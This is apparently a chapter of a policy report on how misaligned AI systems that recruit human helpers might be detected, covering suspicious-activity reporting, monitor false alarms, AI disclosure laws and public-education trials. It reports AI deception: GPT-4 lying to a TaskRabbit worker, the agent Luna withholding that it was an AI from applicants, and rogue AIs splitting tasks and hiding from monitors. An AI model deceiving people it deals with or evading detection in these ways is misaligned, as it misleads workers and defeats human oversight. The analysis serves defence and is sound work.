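### How many reports lead anywhere

American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The UK Financial Intelligence Unit (UKFIU) received 866,616 in the year to March 2025. Banks filed about 85 per cent of these UK reports, according to figures in the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report*.

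Neither country publishes the share of reports that investigators use. In the United States, about 20,000 of the SARs filed in fiscal 2025, or 0.4 per cent, named someone under investigation in five FBI programmes, including those for financial crime and terrorism. The share that investigators use is higher, because hundreds of other agencies also use the reports and some reports become useful only years later.

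Reports help investigators more with suspects they have already found than with finding new ones. Criminal investigators at the US tax agency had at least one report on the main suspect in 88.6 per cent of the cases they opened, counting both SARs and cash reports, but only 11.7 per cent of their cases began with a report. Reports would therefore be weak against a rogue AI that uses a new name with every worker, since investigators would not know what name to search for. If they had identified one of its human fronts, they could search for that person.

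The results of British requests for consent are clearer. The UKFIU received 57,666 of them, according to the IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026), and refusals kept £382.6 million from suspects. The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* reports that the requests led to 2,048 measures against assets, such as account freezes, or about one for every 28 requests.

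Official figures for the cost are harder to find. FinCEN claims to have saved businesses $10 billion through deregulation, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*, but that figure covers much more than SARs. As a rough illustration, if each American report takes two hours to prepare, the reports occupy more than 5,000 full-time staff, not counting the time banks spend on alerts they investigate and dismiss.

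### Why heavier fines can make reports less useful

A bank can be fined for failing to report a payment that later turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent customer. Takáts argues that under these rules, raising the fine can leave investigators knowing less.

His model starts with a single payment that is money laundering with probability α. The bank examines it and gets a high or low signal, which is correct with probability δ. After a high signal, the probability of money laundering is αδ / (αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ)).

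If α is 1 per cent and δ is 90 per cent, a high signal raises the probability to 8.3 per cent and a low signal reduces it to 0.11 per cent. A bank that reports only payments with a high signal gives investigators a group of payments worth examining. If it reports every payment, the probability for each report is 1 per cent, and investigators are no better off than if the bank had reported nothing.

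In a hypothetical example, a report costs the bank $50, and investigators discover one in ten cases of laundering that the bank failed to report. If the fine is $100,000, the bank expects to lose about $11 by not reporting a payment with a low signal, so it doesn't file. If the fine is $1 million, the expected loss rises to $112, and the bank reports everything.

Takáts proposes lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, so that they have a reason not to file weak ones. He also concludes that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because investigators search harder for very harmful crimes and so are more likely to discover a missing report. But legislators frightened of a rogue AI would probably set the highest fines they could.

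Some penalty is still necessary, because few American banks complied with their reporting duties before the Bank of Boston was fined in 1985. But fines have grown much larger since Takáts wrote. His examples ranged from $24 million to $50 million, while FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025.

The evidence for his argument is mixed. In the US, fines and reports both rose in the decade before his paper while prosecutions for money laundering fell, but prosecutions can fall for many reasons. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to poor ones.

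In *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) studied Italy from 2009 to 2012, after new rules called for banks to use more of their own judgement. They concluded that banks were probably reporting more innocent customers but also missing fewer launderers, though they inferred the second result from a model. More reports can therefore be worth having if investigators have time to read them.

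In October 2025, US regulators reduced some of the pressure to file by telling banks that a transaction does not need a SAR just because it is near the $10,000 limit, and that they need not document each decision not to file. The UK has concentrated on technology. Most British firms now file through a new portal, and police have begun using a new system to search the reports, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs in Action*. Neither country has adopted Takáts's fee.

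### Who would report work directed by an AI

Each company involved sees something different, and so do the workers.

| Who would report | What might look suspicious |
|---|---|
| Gig platform | One requester uses several names, or pays many strangers to open accounts |
| Cloud company | New accounts appear just after it closes others, and run the same software |
| AI company | An agent hires people or moves money when its user asked for neither |
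| Worker | A client wants purchases made in the worker's name and won't explain why |

All of these have innocent explanations. A company that tests apps, for instance, may pay strangers to open accounts. The AI company usually has the best evidence because it can compare the user's instructions with what the agent did, unless the AI runs on computers the company doesn't control.

An AI company has the strongest reason to keep quiet, because it would be reporting a fault in its own product, perhaps to the officials who could fine it, whereas a bank reports its customers. Employees would therefore need a way to report the fault themselves. FinCEN runs a similar programme for people who know of violations of the banking rules, and it evaluated 198 new tips in fiscal 2025.

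A financial intelligence unit is the natural place to combine the reports, because it already receives reports from banks and can pass them to the police. The UK Financial Intelligence Unit would need help from people who can recognise an AI agent's behaviour, such as staff at the AI Security Institute. Workers could also report to the unit. The National Crime Agency says individuals in the UK can already file suspicious activity reports, though only about money laundering and terrorist financing.

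The unit could also ask companies about specific suspects. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, investigators with good grounds to suspect someone can ask thousands of financial firms, through FinCEN, whether they have dealt with that person. In fiscal 2025 they asked about 6,883 people and companies and got 64,259 positive answers, an average of more than nine each. If a gig platform found one suspicious requester, the unit could ask other platforms about that requester to locate the rest of a split project, without companies having to hand over records of every task.

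The ban on warning customers would need an exception for honest users, such as a programmer whose AI assistant hires people without his knowledge. The ban makes more sense when the account holder seems to be helping the AI, or when the only known contact is an address the AI may be monitoring.

### Finding 100 tasks among 10 million

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when its target is very rare. In this hypothetical example, platforms handle 10 million tasks in a year, and 100 of them serve a rogue AI. The test catches 90 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The right-hand column shows the same test with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

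| | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | about 100,000 | about 10,000 |
| Alarms that are true | 1 in 1,112 | 1 in 112 |
| Time to review them, at ten minutes each | 16,700 hours | 1,700 hours |

The lower rate reduces the work from about ten full-time reviewers to one. That reviewer would still see 111 harmless tasks for each task that mattered, and could easily dismiss that one out of habit. For half of the alarms to be correct, the test would have to wrongly flag no more than nine harmless tasks in a million.

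Current monitors fall far short of that. Brown and colleagues' monitor, even at its best, wrongly refused about 1.5 per cent of harmless conversations. Gig platforms would also have less text to judge.

Investigators don't need to catch every task. If the 100 tasks belong to five projects of 20 tasks each, one true alarm may be enough to find a whole project, so the platforms could use a much stricter test. If the test caught only 20 per cent of the rogue AI's tasks but wrongly flagged just 0.01 per cent of the others, it would produce about 20 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so one alarm in 51 would be true. Each project would still have a 99 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm (1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99).

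This calculation assumes that the test catches or misses each task independently. If an AI's writing style makes its tasks look harmless, the test could miss all 20. Still, a strict test with a good follow-up seems a better use of reviewers' time than a sensitive test with 100,000 false alarms. Heavy fines for missed reports would push platforms towards the sensitive test.

### When AI companies tell the police about users

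AI companies already report some users, mainly over threats of violence. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a resident of Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, over signs of possible violent intent. Staff considered telling the police but decided that the conversations did not justify it, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). The resident carried out a mass shooting there in February 2026.

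O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that an automated system flags an account, and human reviewers then decide whether to close it and whether to involve the police. In June 2025 the reviewers looked for credible and imminent planning and found none.

OpenAI has since relaxed that standard. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company reports them. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the June 2025 account under the new criteria. She also promised Canadian police a direct contact.

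After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. Closing an account without telling anyone outside the company may only lead the user to open another. A committed helper could do the same, or switch to another company's chatbot.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler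 Ridge shooting*).

Canada's government responded with Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which also covers large chatbot services. The bill would require a new regulator to issue guidelines on when chatbot companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) of a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The text published by the Parliament of Canada does not expressly require the companies to report anyone to the police, but they would have to disclose their criteria for notifying the RCMP, if they have any, and how often they did so. Their employees could complain to the regulator and ask it to keep their names confidential.

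None of this is law yet. A parliamentary committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting in mid-November 2026 (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026) and will turn to amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, which campaigns against Bill C-34, objects that companies will send harmless conversations to the police to protect themselves. In the Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, he argues that the bill's duties are vague and notes that penalties can reach 3 per cent of global revenue.

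This is close to Takáts's argument about banks, though the bill sets no explicit penalty for failing to report someone to the police. The lawsuits may matter more, because British Columbia is suing over a report that OpenAI did not make, while a user whom the company wrongly reports may never find out and so may never sue. A company in that position has good reason to report more people.

The new criteria cover users who may hurt someone, so they would miss most of the people who help a misaligned AI system. A man who rents a server for his companion chatbot threatens nobody, and neither does an agent that hires couriers. An AI company would need separate criteria based on what the AI is doing, such as seeking money, accounts or computing power that its user didn't ask for. When a case meets those criteria, the company should usually alert its own safety team first, because that team can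 stop the agent, and also report the case to the authorities if the agent has already recruited people or escaped the company's control.

### Reports from people who have been approached

Russian intelligence services recruit Ukrainians online, including teenagers, to set fire to vehicles or plant bombs. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, asks citizens to report recruitment attempts through a hotline and a chatbot. It is unclear how many attacks these reports have prevented.

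People who report a recruiter's approach have read the messages and may have a payment address or account name. An investigator can also take over the conversation and learn what the recruiter wants next. Reporting quickly also helps. FinCEN runs a programme that traces stolen money after victims complain, and in fiscal 2025 its partners froze half of the $362.6 million that victims reported.

The Ukrainian approach would transfer well to an AI that openly asks for something wrong. Someone who receives a message from an AI asking for help escaping its developer knows the message is unusual, just as a Ukrainian teenager knows that burning an army car is a crime. Few harmless messages would resemble it, so most reports would be worth following up.

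A hotline for reporting anything strange, though, would do about as badly as the less accurate test. If 2 per cent of workers become suspicious and half of those tell someone, as in the earlier illustration, the rogue AI's 100 tasks would produce one report. If workers also reported one in every 10,000 harmless tasks, there would be about 1,000 false reports as well.

A hotline should ask about a few specific things, such as a request to open an account for someone else or to keep a stranger's computer at home. It should also be able to check where reports come from, since an AI could flood the hotline with invented ones.

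Wilfully blind helpers will rarely call, because they would have to admit what they suspected and give up the pay. A promise not to prosecute people who report early might persuade some of them. Sympathetic helpers may see a call to the police as a betrayal of the AI, but a relative might call if the person who answered could offer advice without having to open a criminal case. Committed helpers won't report themselves, but a colleague may notice an engineer copying a model out of a data centre.

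## Do people know when an AI is giving them instructions?

A worker can report that an AI tried to recruit her only if she knows it was an AI. Several laws now require AI systems to identify themselves, but most of these laws are meant to protect shoppers, voters and chatbot users.

Suppose an AI agent texts Nadia, a self-employed courier, and offers her $60 to take a parcel from an office to a storage unit. It calls itself Sam and gives no sign of being an AI.

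### California's bot law

California's *SB 1001* (2018) was the first US state law to require disclosure of bots. It bans using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the bot's user also intends to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to influence a purchase, a sale or a vote. Under the state's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

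Companies that run online platforms are exempt. Victims cannot sue under the bot law itself, but Mondaq notes that they and regulators may try California's unfair competition law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

Nadia is selling a service, so a court might accept that the job is a commercial transaction, but the rest of the law fits her case badly. It defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or app, which probably excludes a private text message. If Sam described the parcel and the pay accurately, it is also hard to argue that anyone deceived her about the content of the message.

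The law applies only to people and legal entities such as companies. If Nadia's real client told an agent to arrange a delivery and the agent decided on its own to pose as Sam, the client had no intent to mislead her. If a rogue AI sent the texts, there is nobody to punish. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would amend the law, but it stalled in committee in August 2025.

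### The EU AI Act

Nadia would be better protected if she worked in France, because Article 50 of the EU's AI Act would apply. The EU postponed several parts of the Act in 2026, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) and Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) confirm that Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The main exception was a duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. According to Reed Smith, systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and that deadline has passed.

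The first paragraph of Article 50 applies to the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The provider must design the system so that people know they are dealing with an AI by the time they first interact with it. The duty does not apply if this is already obvious, or if the law authorises the system for police work. Breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation.

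This duty extends beyond sales and consumer chat. Stephenson Harwood's examples include AI agents, and the people they must inform can be workers as well as customers. Nadia should therefore learn from the first text what Sam is.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) sets out who would be responsible for disclosure. A provider must build disclosure into the agent regardless of who uses it, so it cannot shift responsibility to a customer who hired Nadia for a private errand. A platform that only passes the messages on has no duty under the Act, though the Commission encourages platforms to preserve any marks. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

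If nobody controlled the agent, regulators could still ask whether its original provider had designed it properly. A provider whose agent identified itself reliably until it escaped would have a good defence. Under the guidelines, unauthorised use in the EU also should not by itself make a foreign provider liable if it never offered the system there. A rogue copy of such a system could text Nadia without anyone breaking Article 50.

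### Newer state laws in the US

Several more states have laws that took effect in 2025 or 2026. The main ones cover consumers, users of companion chatbots and employees.

| Law | Who must disclose | When | Main exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah SB 226 | Businesses dealing with consumers | When a consumer clearly asks; licensed professionals must sometimes disclose unasked | Systems that identify themselves throughout | Up to $2,500 per violation |
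| Maine LD 1727 | Anyone who uses a chatbot in trade with consumers | When a reasonable consumer could take it for a human | Chatbots that nobody would mistake for a human | Up to $10,000 per intentional violation |
| New York's AI companion law | Companies that operate AI companions | At the start, and every three hours in a long conversation | Customer service and workplace tools | Up to $15,000 a day |
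| California SB 243 | Companies that operate companion chatbots | When a reasonable user could take it for a human; every three hours for children | Customer service bots, some game characters and voice assistants | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Employers | When they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal | Probably the hiring of independent contractors | Remedies under the state's Human Rights Act |

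None of these laws clearly covers Nadia. She isn't buying anything, and Sam is not her companion. The Illinois law comes closest because it deals with work, but she is self-employed. Even an employee might learn from the notice that the company uses AI in hiring, but not that the manager texting her is an AI. All five laws apply to businesses or people, so they penalize no one when a rogue AI sends the messages.

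### Can people tell unaided?

The best evidence comes from a Turing test, in which a judge chats with a human and a machine and has to pick the human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a site for paid research participants. In each game, a judge texted both partners at once for five minutes, and the researchers analysed 1,023 games.

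Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the real person. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 56 per cent, which is not significantly different from guessing. The researchers had told both models to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When they told the models only to convince the judge they were human, the scores fell to 36 and 38 per cent. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, got 23 per cent.

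The Prolific participants did slightly worse than the students against GPT-4.5, judging it to be the human 76 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the students. They are probably the better guide to how gig workers would do, because they already do paid online tasks for strangers. Knowledge of language models and frequent use of chatbots had no consistent effect on accuracy, so people may not get better at spotting AI with practice.

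Nadia is in a weaker position than the judges, who knew that one of their two partners was a machine and were trying to find out which. She has no reason to wonder whether Sam is a machine, and no human to compare Sam with. Models have also improved a great deal since early 2025. Nadia has longer than the judges' five minutes and could ask to speak to Sam by phone, but AI agents now hold phone conversations too.

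The judges who did best said something strange to see how their partner reacted, or used phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions". Most clients would dislike a courier testing them this way. Judges asked their partners directly whether they were human in only 19 per cent of games, even though the aim was to identify the machine. A rule like Utah's, which depends mainly on the consumer asking, would therefore do little for people who don't suspect they are dealing with an AI. The rule also works only if the answer is honest, and GPT-4 lied to the TaskRabbit worker who asked in 2023.

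### What an AI employer told its applicants

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents in real businesses, has let two of them hire staff. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and a three-year shop lease, and told it to make a profit. Ryan reports in *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?* that within five minutes Luna was advertising for staff on several job sites and had uploaded the company's registration papers to verify the business. The job sites could confirm that a real company was hiring, but not who would make the decisions.

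Luna interviewed 20 people by phone. According to Leib (2026), in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, it said it was an AI when applicants asked directly but did not always volunteer this. The founders told Leib that they only watched the hiring, so Luna apparently chose this approach itself. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna's reason was that mentioning that it was an AI in the job listing would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role".

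California's bot law probably would not have applied to Luna, since Luna answered truthfully when asked and nobody at Andon Labs seems to have intended to mislead anyone. Under Article 50, Andon Labs would probably count as the provider, because it built and deployed Luna. It would then have had to make sure that every applicant knew Luna was an AI.

The applicants were safer than Nadia because a company backed the agent. The two people Luna hired are employees of Andon Labs with guaranteed pay, according to Fortune (2026). In August 2026, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and staff at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* reports that Luna was still managing the shop in December.

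Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm with an AI manager called Mona. Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista, thought the job advert was a joke, partly because it appeared on 1 April. He took the job after a 30-minute interview with the AI. He told Farrant (*Would you take orders from a chatbot?*, 2026) that Mona was "surprisingly a good boss" who gave him plenty of freedom.

NDTV's *From Hiring Baristas To Creating Menu* adds that Mona messages him at all hours of the night and regularly asks him to pay for purchases with his own money. A rogue AI might make the same request so that it could buy something without using its own account. Mona seems to be merely disorganised (it also bought 15 kilograms of tinned tomatoes that the café couldn't use), and an employee who knows his boss is an AI may attribute an odd request to incompetence.

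### Does knowing change what people do?

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI has had large effects in some experiments. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Voice chatbots that did not disclose that they were chatbots sold as much as experienced salespeople. When they disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent.

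In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Bots were better than human players at getting people to cooperate, but only when people didn't know they were playing a bot.

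Both experiments predate ChatGPT, and people have since become used to talking to AI. A customer who hangs up on a sales call also loses nothing, whereas a courier who turns down a job loses $60. Hundreds of thousands of people have signed up to work for AI agents on RentAHuman, and Grzelczak took a job with one. The effect on paid work is therefore probably much smaller than 80 per cent, but no experiment seems to have measured it.

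If disclosure puts people off, honest businesses also have a reason to avoid it. Luna expected to lose good applicants by disclosing, and a delivery company might expect to lose couriers. Legislators who want reliable disclosure will need penalties large enough to outweigh that loss.

### When a missing label is a warning

A rogue AI can ignore all these laws. Disclosure might still expose it indirectly, because an unlabelled AI would be suspicious if every honest agent carried a label. But humans don't carry labels either, so Nadia can't tell whether an unlabelled text comes from a rogue AI or an ordinary person who wants a parcel moved.

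The usefulness of a missing label as a sign of a rogue AI depends on how many humans are still hiring. In a hypothetical example, couriers receive 10,000 requests, including ten unlabeled ones from a rogue AI.

| | Humans send most requests | AI agents send most requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from humans | 6,000 | 100 |
| Requests from honest agents | 3,990 | 9,890 |
| Requests from the rogue AI | 10 | 10 |
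| Rogue share of unlabelled requests, if all honest agents carry labels | 1 in 601 | 1 in 11 |
| The same, if 5% of honest agents' requests lack labels | 1 in 621 | 1 in 60 |

Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a rogue AI. If humans do most of the hiring, a request without an AI label is only slightly more likely than that to come from the rogue AI. If agents do nearly all of the hiring, a missing label is a good reason to ask questions, but only if honest agents almost never forget theirs. RentAHuman, where some requesters are mislabelled, is far from meeting these conditions.

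The label would also have to be hard to fake. If Sam could just type "I am a registered assistant of a delivery company", a rogue AI would do so and gain Nadia's trust. A reliable label needs a register of agents, each with a responsible person or company, and a digital signature on every message that only the registered agent can produce. Nadia's phone or gig app would have to check the signature and show her the result, and whoever runs the register would have to cancel an agent's label quickly if it misbehaved. Ordinary text messages don't carry such signatures, so the system would have to start inside apps.

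The machine-readable marks that Article 50 requires are a poor substitute. One way to mark AI-written text is to build a statistical pattern into the choice of words, but a short message, such as one about collecting a parcel at three o'clock, has too few words to show much of a pattern. A rogue AI running on its own servers could also leave the mark out.

Even perfect labeling would leave two gaps. A misaligned agent that still works through its user's account, as Hannah Fry's agent Cass did, would have a genuine label. A rogue AI could also pay a human to send the texts, which would then need no label. Platforms could ask senders to prove they are human, which would somewhat reduce everyone's privacy, but a hired human would pass the check.

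Disclosure rules may be more useful to AI companies than to couriers. If a company has trained its agent to always identify itself as an AI, a message in which the agent claims to be a man called Sam is clearly a fault. The company can automatically search outgoing messages for such claims, and an agent that is hiring someone has few innocent reasons to make one. This search would have caught GPT-4's claim that it had a vision impairment. It works only while the agent runs on servers the company can monitor, but at that stage the company can still stop the agent.

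### People who already know

If Sam did identify itself as an AI, Nadia would still not know what the parcel was for. She might ask who was responsible for the agent, and she could check the answer. A wilfully blind helper would be less likely to ask, and could take the disclosure as a sign that the job was legitimate.

Sympathetic helpers help an AI because it is an AI. Under New York's law, the companion chatbot would have to remind the man using it every three hours that he was not talking to a human, but he already knows that, and it is why he thinks the chatbot needs him to rent a server. Cass told the newspaper editor that it was an AI as part of its appeal for help, while Luna didn't tell applicants because it expected the truth to put them off. A misaligned AI could choose between these approaches for each person it contacts. Disclosure laws can at best stop an AI from hiding what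 it is, which it has no reason to do with a sympathetic helper.

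## Does public education stop people from helping?

Public education could teach people like Nadia, the courier, which jobs to refuse, since a misaligned AI system may not tell them what it is. It could help them recognise a suspicious request, explain the legal consequences of agreeing to it, and tell them where to report it.

Learning to recognise a misaligned AI's request matters most for unwitting helpers, who would usually refuse if they understood it. Legal information could help people like Harry, the money mule who didn't know the law, and could take away a wilfully blind helper's excuse. Hotline details are useful to anyone who turns down a request. A sympathetic helper might reconsider after learning that a chatbot can make up a story about being deleted, though nobody seems to have tested this. Committed helpers already know most of what a campaign could tell them.

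### Warnings to the general public

In late September 2020 the Danish bank Spar Nord used its online banking site to warn clients over 40 about callers who pretend to be from the bank, the police or the tax office. It told them to hang up if a caller asked for their login codes. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) compared 247 fraud victims from the six months before and after the warning with 1,200 other clients.

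Two methods tested whether the message affected fraud. Difference-in-differences compares the change in fraud among clients who got the message with the change among those who didn't. Regression discontinuity compares clients just above the age limit with clients just below it, who should otherwise be similar. Neither method showed a significant effect.

A small benefit is still possible. To get enough data for the second method, the researchers had to include everyone aged 23 to 57, and only 37 of those clients were fraud victims. But the message had a fair chance to work, because it was mainly about phone fraud, which 149 of the 247 victims had fallen for.

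More personal warnings have done better. Jensen and colleagues describe a 2014 trial in which volunteers phoned 895 past fraud victims in the United States, then tried a mock fraud on them two or four weeks later. People who had received a warning were less likely to fall for it. A warning about the same type of fraud led more people to refuse outright, but its effect seemed to fade, while the effect of a warning about a different type did not. In a 2022 trial with 2,600 people, a short video or text reduced interest in fraudulent investments. The effect lasted at least six months if people got a reminder after three months. Both trials measured how people responded to invented offers, whereas the Danish study counted real losses.

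Public education can make people more suspicious without making them better judges. Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023), in *Can you spot a scam?*, showed 1,000 people in Kenya eight scam messages and four genuine ones. Halfway through, a randomly chosen half read common tips, such as to look out for spelling mistakes, unknown senders and requests for a PIN. They then recognised more of the scams but also mistook more genuine messages for scams, so their overall accuracy did not significantly improve, although they became more confident. The tips seemed to improve accuracy only among people with more education or more experience of digital payments.

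If gig workers reacted the same way, they would turn down honest work along with the AI's tasks. Some of the tips, such as looking for spelling mistakes, would also be useless against an AI, which rarely makes them.

### Phishing training

Employers have tested this kind of education on a much larger scale. They send staff fake phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a link, and anyone who clicks is shown a training page.

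The best recent trial followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider, for eight months (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*). The organisation randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group that saw only an error message after clicking a simulated phishing link. Trained employees clicked these links 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group.

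The choice of email mattered far more. About 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 31 per cent for one about holiday policy. By the end, 56 per cent of employees had clicked at least once. More than half of visits to the training pages lasted ten seconds or less.

Compulsory training in advance did no better in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025). Rozema and Davis randomly assigned 12,511 employees of a financial technology company to a lecture, a lecture with exercises, or no training, and then sent each person one imitation phishing email. Neither course significantly changed how many people clicked or reported the email. The untrained group had only 462 members, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. Fifteen per cent of people sent a hard-to-spot email clicked, compared with 7 per cent of those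 sent an easy-to-spot one.

Training may even make people more likely to click on phishing emails. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,341 university employees through 17 imitation phishing campaigns. Those who clicked on one email, and so saw a training page, clicked on the next one 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for everyone else. Much of this gap exists because some people are more likely to click anyway, but the paper estimates that clicking and seeing the page added between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, perhaps because people learned that nothing bad happened. Pages that urged people to report suspicious emails could largely remove this effect.

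*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is much more encouraging. It reports that susceptibility to phishing fell by 52 per cent within six to eight months at an organisation with more than 1,300 employees. However, its design did not fully rule out other causes. Ho and colleagues point out that click rates can also fall because later emails are easier to spot.

People take longer to decide whether to accept a job than to click on a link, so education might help gig workers more than it helps office staff. But a phishing email usually contains some clue, such as an odd web address. If an AI has split a project well, Nadia's parcel job will look exactly like an honest one, so no course can teach her to tell them apart.

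### Adverts for people who are already looking

Police in the UK may have had more success with a message to a much narrower audience. In a denial-of-service attack, someone floods a website or a gamer's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks for as little as $10 a month. According to *Alerting consciences to reduce cybercrime* (2022), many people who start experimenting with them do not know they are illegal.

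From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. The adverts warned young people that the attacks were illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared attacks on British and American internet addresses, assuming that attackers mostly choose targets in their own country.

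| Slope of the trend in attacks (scaled so that both countries start at 100) | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| During 2017, before the adverts | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| While the adverts ran in the UK | −0.1 | 6.8 |

Attacks stopped increasing in the UK while their growth in the US sped up. UK attacks began to rise again after August 2018, about two months after the adverts ended.

This was not a randomised trial, so something else happening in Britain at the same time could have affected the result. In the week before Christmas 2017, a British court sentenced a 19-year-old for offences linked to a large booter. But Collier and colleagues found that the fall in attacks after the sentencing lasted only about three weeks, so the sentencing is unlikely to explain six months without growth.

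The adverts had several advantages over the Danish bank's message. They reached people who were about to do something specific, and told them one simple fact that many didn't know. They were also unlikely to frighten off honest customers. The National Crime Agency has since launched another round of adverts.

Recruiters can also buy adverts. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that police were competing for advertising space with booters, services that sell denial-of-service attacks. It also reported that many booters claimed to be lawful and that would-be customers were eager to believe them.

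A similar campaign could reach someone who searches for ways to make money from a bank account. It might also reach a man looking for a way to save his companion chatbot from deletion, and offer him someone to talk to. It would not reach Nadia, who has no reason to search for anything before she collects a parcel.

### Warnings at the moment of decision

A platform or bank can reach people like Nadia just before they accept a task or make a payment. *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) tested this with an imitation banking app. Each of the 8,958 British participants handled three payment requests, such as an invoice for a new kitchen, and one of the three was fraudulent. The researchers paid participants for making genuine payments and avoiding the fraudulent one.

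Warnings that stressed how much people could lose reduced the share who fell for the fraud by 18 per cent. The effect faded with repetition and was no longer significant when the fraud came third. An app that warned only about risky payments and added prominent buttons to cancel or postpone them reduced the share by 81 per cent. The buttons seem to have mattered more than the wording, and they still worked when the fraud came third.

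These figures probably overstate how well a warning could work in practice. No fraudster was on the phone urging participants to hurry, and the fraudulent requests contained clues that they were fraudulent. The app's risk assessment sometimes flagged honest payments but apparently never missed a fraudulent one, and no bank or gig platform could guarantee that.

Evidence from real customers is weaker. The Paypers' *NAB adopts scam warnings and drives USD 48 mln in abandoned payments* reports that customers of an Australian bank abandoned $48.5 million in payments in 2024 after the bank introduced scam warnings. Some of these payments may have been legitimate, and some customers might have stopped without a warning.

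A warning also has to match what the person thinks is happening. The money mule Kathryn got a warning from her bank about investments, which didn't match what she thought was happening. A gig platform can avoid this mistake by describing the task: "This client wants you to open an account in your own name for someone else to use." The worker can see that this warning applies without having to decide whether the client is a fraudster or an AI.

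A button that postpones the decision could be especially useful because it gives people time to talk to someone. Jensen and colleagues found that bank clients with a partner were less likely to become fraud victims in all but one of the difference-in-differences models that included partner status. They suggest that people may discuss a payment with their partner before making it, though couples could also differ from single people in other ways.

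### Campaigns against money muling

Campaigns against money muling are the closest model for a campaign against helping misaligned AI systems, but no published evaluation seems to show that one has reduced muling. There is room for education. In the survey by Jeffreson and colleagues, 53 per cent of respondents had never heard of money muling or didn't know what the term meant. *Money mules*, from the Belgian banking federation Febelfin, reports that 14 per cent of young people in an early 2025 survey were willing to give a stranger their bank card and PIN.

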